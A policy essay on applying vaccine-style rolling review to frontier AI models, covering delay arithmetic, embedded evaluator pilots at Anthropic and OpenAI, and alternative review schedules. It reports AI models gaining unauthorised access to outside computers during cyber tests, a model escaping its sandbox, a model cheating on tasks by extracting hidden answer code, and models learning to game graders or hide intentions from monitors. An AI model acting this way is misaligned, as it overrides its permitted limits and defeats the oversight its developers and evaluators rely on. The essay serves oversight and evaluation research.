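Before approval, only trial volunteers receive a vaccine, and doctors monitor them, but an AI model may be writing its developer's software while reviewers are still assessing the model. In July 2026 Anthropic used its most capable model only internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

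When a late result cancels an approval for internal use, the company can cut off access to the model in minutes, but code the model wrote is still in the company's systems, and examples it generated may already be part of another model's training data. The reviewer therefore also has to trace where the model's output has been used. Johnson reports that Anthropic plans to experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to help train future ones. A late result during that wait could still prevent the problem from spreading to those models.

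Testing can also cause harm, and the company may not notice for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' computer systems during cyber tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. When the company found it in August, Opus 4.6 had been on sale for six months.

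Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. It could not have done this search without stored transcripts, so a reviewer who approves internal use should require the company to keep its transcripts.

OpenAI faced a similar problem when an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. The company responded by pausing frontier training efforts and moving resources to safety work, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites that summer's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face and the early results on Astra as evidence of growing risks.

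The other difference from vaccines is that a released model can't always be withdrawn. Health authorities can stop using a vaccine and destroy the remaining doses, and OpenAI could replace the faulty GPT-4o because customers reached it through OpenAI's own servers. But once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using, changing and sharing them. A late result can still help defenders prepare, but neither the company nor a regulator can restrict or halt use of the copies.

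Published weights cannot be recalled, so a reviewer should not allow publication while any important question is open, even if the developer has a deadline for answering it. EMA could accept such deadlines for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine partly because it could change or suspend the authorisation. A developer could first offer the model through its own servers for a few months, so that late results have time to appear while the model can still be withdrawn. Theft of the weights is just as irreversible, so reviewers should recheck security first when a model's cyber score jumps.

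### Automatic cancellation or judgement

Late results tend to arrive when the pressure to release a model is greatest. The company has announced a date, competitors are close behind, and the reviewer who gave the original sign-off would have to admit that it no longer holds. The reviewer and the company have less to argue about if they agreed months earlier that a certain score cancels the sign-off. The GPT-4o case supports setting such rules in advance, because people who were free to use their judgement heard a warning and released the update anyway.

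The same case also shows the weakness of automatic rules. Every measured result was good, so no rule based on scores would have stopped the update. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make standard claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. An automatic rule needs a claim that can be checked this way, so it may work fairly well for hacking tasks but badly for deception.

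Thresholds also need interpretation. Even with extensive access to internal data, METR could say only that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and it still considered the risk low. Automatically cancelling the sign-off might have stopped the use of those models for no good reason. A developer that knows exactly which score cancels a sign-off also has a reason to put less effort into eliciting the model's capabilities, since that keeps the score down.

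It seems best to suspend the sign-off automatically and leave the final decision to judgement. Any result on a predefined list would trigger suspension at once, and a reviewer could also suspend the sign-off for an unlisted reason, such as testers' unease. Someone other than the original reviewer would have to give written reasons for reinstating it. Reinstatement should be harder than suspension because a mistaken reinstatement could lead to the release of a dangerous model that can't be recalled, while a mistaken suspension only causes delay. Before a model's weights are published, reinstatement should also require a repeated test.

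Those reasons should also be public wherever possible. Cotra objects to opaque judgement because other researchers can't examine the evidence, so nobody can develop safety standards from it. Companies will still withhold some details, and these can matter. In October, after seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, METR's reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

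## How much delay rolling review would save, and what it would cost

Rolling review lets reviewers do much of their reading and testing before the final weeks leading up to release, but if a late result cancels an earlier sign-off, they may have to redo some of that work in those weeks. Whether rolling review saves time overall depends on how often this happens and how long the repeated work takes.

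Suppose a full review after training takes *R* days. Under rolling review only the last batch remains at that point, and it takes *r* days. With probability *q*, a late finding forces another *w* days of rework. The average delay to release is then

*r* + *qw*

so rolling review saves time on average when *qw* is less than *R* − *r*.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a full review takes 30 days, reviewing the last batch of evidence takes 10, and late findings force 25 days of rework in 30% of cases. The average delay under rolling review is then 10 + 0.3 × 25 = 17.5 days, compared with 30 for the full review. The two delays are equal when *q*, the share of cases that need rework, is (30 − 10)/25 = 0.8, so rolling review would be faster on average if fewer than 80% of cases needed rework.

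The 17.5 days is an average. Seven in ten releases take 10 days, and three in ten take 35, which is longer than the full review. A company that has promised customers a date may care more about the 35-day case than about the average.

The comparison also understates the time rolling review saves, because it counts rework on one side only. If a review at the end would uncover the same fault, the company would have to fix it then as well, and rolling review would save the full 20 days. Strictly, *w* should include only the extra work, such as rebuilding a filter that the company had designed around a cancelled sign-off. The formula can also overstate the saving, because ten days of final testing may miss a fault that 30 days would have found, and the miss would count as time saved.

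### What real test lengths do to the answer

Reported AI tests vary widely in length. External testers had a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and the UK AI Security Institute had three working days with an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. The EU Code's 20 business days come to about 28 calendar days, and the American executive order allows up to 30.

Two studies inside OpenAI are longer. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work by a nonprofit research lab, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months. They suggest how long a thorough assessment takes, though neither is a pre-release check.

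The table still uses the invented figures of 25 days of rework and a 30% chance. The last batch takes three days in the top row and 10 days in every other row.

| Length of full review | Average delay under rolling review | Difference | Break-even chance of a late finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days (Claude Sonnet 4) | 10.5 days | 3.5 days slower | 16% |
| 28 days (EU Code) | 17.5 days | 10.5 days faster | 72% |
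| 30 days (US maximum) | 17.5 days | 12.5 days faster | 80% |
| 42 days (Transluce's pilot) | 17.5 days | 24.5 days faster | None: always faster |
| About 120 days (Apollo's pilot) | 17.5 days | About 100 days faster | None: always faster |

If a developer gives outside reviewers only a week, rolling review would save almost no time, and on these numbers it would make releases slightly later. The reason to start early would then be better testing. If governments or companies want reviews that last a month or more, starting early could save weeks.

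The length of the rework matters just as much. OpenAI took 25 days to go from announcing that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability in Astra to confirming the rating, and the new safeguards took further work. *Beware delaying public deployment* reported that Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos from the public for four months and had not yet released it. If rework took 120 days, the average delay in the first illustration would rise to 46 days and the break-even chance would fall to 17%. But competent reviewers would have noticed what Mythos could do whether they looked early or late, so rolling review would have caused little of that wait.

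Nobody has measured *q*. Some late findings come from use rather than tests. OpenAI paused access to an internal model that could work alone for long periods, after staff saw behaviour that the company's tests had missed. It built new tests and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access. Such cases attract attention because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate the rate across all models. A chance of 30% is a guess, and it could easily be too low for a first attempt at rolling review.

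Companies also have a reason to shorten the review of the last batch, because it is the only part that holds up a release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its own outside testers had confirmed this for the version it launched. The institute could not properly verify the final configuration. Setting *r* to zero in a rolling review would have the same effect, because the early finding would be useful but nobody independent would know whether the repair worked.

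The delay before release is an incomplete measure of rolling review's value. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding a model back from the public is not enough if the company continues to develop it and use it internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that the break-in at Hugging Face arose so early in development that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught it. Early review might therefore be worth doing even if it saved no time.

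### Reviewers' time and companies' secrets

European regulators found that rolling review took more staff time per vaccine, and AI testers would have the same problem with a smaller workforce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists expanding audit providers quickly without losing quality among the field's most urgent challenges. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control. That is 24 person-months for one question at one company. A team of six at each of the six companies in the White House agreement described below would occupy 36 specialists full time.

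Some of this work would go into models that companies never release. If one training run in three ended without a release, reviewers who followed every run from the start would do 50% more work per released model. EMA limited this extra work by admitting only vaccines close to an application. An AI reviewer could do the same, but would then lose the batch submitted before training, which holds some of the most durable evidence. Reviewing unreleased models also has some value, because a model that the company keeps for its own use can still do harm, and a reviewer who has followed it will know more about it than one who waits for a launch.

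Giving reviewers access also takes work for each batch. For a single evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide for OpenAI's coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire. Reviewers following a model through five batches would need much of this five times, and would have to check each time that their tools still worked. Teams on the company's premises avoid some of this repetition. OpenAI vets Transluce's staff before they start and gives them devices and a workspace, which it needs to do only once.

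Early review exposes a company's secrets when they are most valuable. Some secrets, such as training data or millions of lines of model reasoning, are valuable only in bulk, so the company can protect them by having reviewers work on its own machines and limiting how much data leaves. Others, such as a change to the training algorithm, can be described in a sentence. Reviewers will remember these, so the company has to rely on a confidentiality agreement. Reviewers can practise on an old training run whose secrets no longer matter, but they can't judge a new model that way.

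Testers are also targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March, attackers stole a key to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. A tester who held checkpoints for months rather than a week would give attackers more time to steal them.

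### Training against the tests

Early findings are useful because the developer can act on them, as Anthropic did when it restored the missing training data for Claude Opus 4. But the developer can also get the model to pass the test without fixing the underlying problem. The crude way is to train the model on the test questions. A well-meaning company can get much the same result by trying one correction after another until the model passes.

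Suppose a test catches a certain fault 80% of the time. The developer tries five corrections, none of which works, and runs the test after each. If the results are independent, there is about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one of the failed corrections passes, which would give the developer a clean result to submit without any cheating.

The model may also learn to behave in whatever way the test rewards. Apollo reports from earlier research with OpenAI that models can increasingly favour what a grader seems to reward over users' instructions as reward-based training goes on. Cotra writes that outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment tests whose results companies publish.

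In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR found it reassuring that the faults were so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. It would worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR added that a test before release cannot settle whether a model has done this, and that finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

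One remedy is to hold some tests back, so that reviewers give the developer feedback from one set during training and reach their verdict using another that the developer has never seen. In the example above, a useless correction that had passed the first test would pass an equally good held-back test only 20% of the time, so both tests would miss the fault in about 13% of cases. This assumes the two tests fail independently. If both rely on the same kind of invented scenario, a model that has learned to recognise one will probably recognise the other.

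Held-back tests also become less effective with reuse. When a model fails one, the developer learns something about the test, and after a few rounds of repair and retesting it is effectively no longer secret. Reviewers who run their questions on the company's servers may reveal them in the logs, so the contract has to specify who can read those logs. New tests take time to write, and the testers with the skill to write them are already busy with rolling review.

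A record of the developer's corrections would also help, because a reviewer who knows that the clean result followed four failed attempts will trust it less. But there is no agreed measure of how much correction is too much. Developers can also leave one source of evidence out of training. METR praised OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, a choice that reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions there.

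Publication rules can make the problem worse. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the assessors publish them. That makes sense for a jailbreak that anyone could copy. But the published report should include the original result and the number of attempted fixes, or readers will see only the version that passed.

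### Reviewers who become reluctant to fail a model

Critics of rolling review for medicines feared that long contact between regulators and companies would create momentum towards approval, and the evidence from the COVID-19 vaccine reviews is mixed. The risk looks greater in AI because the developer decides who can test its models. A testing organisation that offends a developer may lose the access that all its work depends on, whereas EMA's assessors did not need Pfizer's permission to review its vaccine.

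In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

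The point about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent, but those supervisors work for an agency with legal powers. The social ties have not stopped METR from publishing criticism so far. Its October review sharply criticised Anthropic's risk report, although Anthropic could have vetoed the review. METR also wrote that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on confidential information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

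Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for a cooling-off period for anyone moving between a company and an auditor, and for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The field is small and already short of experienced people, and a cooling-off period would make that shortage worse.

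A separate final reviewer who took no part in the earlier batches would address the effect of long contact more directly. This person would read the whole file and give the verdict, without having to admit to an earlier mistake. But the newcomer would need time to learn the file. If the last batch took 15 days instead of 10 as a result, the average delay in the first illustration would rise to 22.5 days and the break-even chance would fall from 80% to 60%. The newcomer would also depend on what the earlier reviewers chose to write down, much as EMA's full committee depends on its lead assessors.

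### Who could do the work now

By late 2026 several organisations had more access to AI companies than any outside tester had a year earlier. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had started to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic cannot veto the six-person team's reports but can require narrow redactions. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, which get less access and more limited rights to publish.

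Redactions limited the evidence in an early report produced through this access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help rival developers. METR was allowed to disclose this and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

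OpenAI followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

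| Who | What they see | What they can publish | Models during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access | Their own reports, with narrow redactions | Within the stated aim, but not the subject of the November report |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected checkpoints, training data, records of corrections, monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can't ask for cuts just because a finding is unfavourable | Yes |
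| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Its own findings, after redactions and possible delays | Yes, for one run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Lessons as the work proceeds; its main readers are OpenAI's researchers | Yes |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, internal alignment tests, transcripts of past training runs | A report on released models only | Only through past transcripts |

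The terms governing what reviewers can see and publish matter for a rolling review. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce has to leave internal-only models out of its public report, so a serious finding about an unreleased model would go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not to the public. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, which start in early December, and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It takes no payment from OpenAI.

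Goodfire's role is the least like a reviewer's. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Goodfire may well find faults that nobody else would, but someone else should judge whether OpenAI has fixed them.

Some outsiders now see models during training, or at least checkpoints and records from it, but none of them is carrying out a rolling review. They chose or negotiated separate research questions, no batch of evidence leads to a sign-off, and nobody has to reach a verdict before a model's release. The pilots could still supply evidence on how long it takes to read a training record and people who have done it, the two things a rolling review most lacks.

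The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, should increase the number of auditors. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

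The deadline is for hiring an auditor, and there is none for finishing an audit. The published dates also don't come with any requirement to show auditors a model in training. OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of meeting its Accord commitments, so the new auditor may change little there. The other companies could choose anything from a team with access to checkpoints to a firm that checks paperwork once a year. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for stronger duties, with both auditing and embedded evaluators among its five principles for legislation. A law could give evaluators access that a company could not withdraw.

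### Four other schedules

Rolling review assesses a single model and ends in a decision about it. Other proposals schedule reviews differently, and some deal better with problems that rolling review handles badly.

Companies could report every quarter, whether or not they were about to release anything. Supporters point out that staff are already rushing before a release, so they will probably do any task tied to it quickly and poorly. They also think that most of the risk comes from models in internal use, so a check before public release comes too late. Quarterly reports don't delay releases, and they spread the reviewers' work evenly over the year.

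The drawback is that a company can train, use and release a model between two reports. The approach is safe only if the current safeguards would also suffice for models developed over the next several months, ideally six. That margin is hard to maintain at the current pace. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 seven weeks after Claude Opus 5.5. If progress speeds up further, the reports would have to be more frequent.

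An assessment over a fixed window is similar to rolling review. METR studied four companies' internal models as they stood between 16 February and 16 March 2026, published its report in May, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year. Because the dates are the same for every company, none can delay the assessment by delaying a release. However, a model that a company starts using on 17 March is not examined until the next window.

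Under a third proposal, the developer would file a checkpoint and then wait a set number of days before release. Reviewers would know how long they had, and the developer would know its earliest launch date. If the period were 30 days and the developer filed with 20 days of training left, it could release the model 10 days after training ended. But the rule has to specify which later changes restart the clock. If every change did, a developer that found a fault on day 25 would have to wait 55 days in total if it fixed the fault, so it might choose not to. But if changes never restarted the clock, the developer could file an early version and release something quite different. A reasonable compromise would be to restart the clock only for training that adds ability, although someone would have to decide which training does.

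*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* proposes the most ambitious alternative, a single timetable for the whole industry. A regulator would raise the limit on the size of training runs every 1 January, treat all models submitted by 30 June as if they had arrived together, and on 31 December approve those that had passed. A model submitted on 30 June would wait 184 days, far longer than in any of the examples above, and one submitted in March would wait even longer.

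The proposal's author intends the wait, because a company that gains nothing by finishing early has less reason to cut corners. Until the end of June, a company can also fix a fault without losing its place, but the regulator would assess later submissions in order of arrival. The regulator's staff would write tests for half the year and apply them for the other half, which suits a small workforce better than launches at unpredictable times. The author concedes that the proposal does not directly regulate dangerous behaviour during training. It also needs a regulator with power over every leading developer, and no such body exists.

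| Schedule | Delay before release | Main advantage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling review | Last batch, plus any rework | A verdict on the exact model | Heavy workload; early sign-offs may fail |
| Quarterly reports | None | Covers internal use; steady workload | A model can come and go between reports |
| Fixed window | None | Same dates for every company | Misses models that appear just afterwards |
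| Wait after filing a checkpoint | Fixed, minus any training still to come | Predictable for both sides | The model may change during the wait |
| Shared timetable | Six months or more | Removes the reward for rushing | Needs a powerful regulator |

Rolling review would work well with quarterly reports. If developers submitted a batch of evidence each quarter for all the models they were training or using internally, reviewers could spread out their work and would see models that never reach the public. Only models heading for release would need a final batch and a verdict. Reviewers would still have little time for the final tests, so developers would need to tell them well in advance when to expect that batch.
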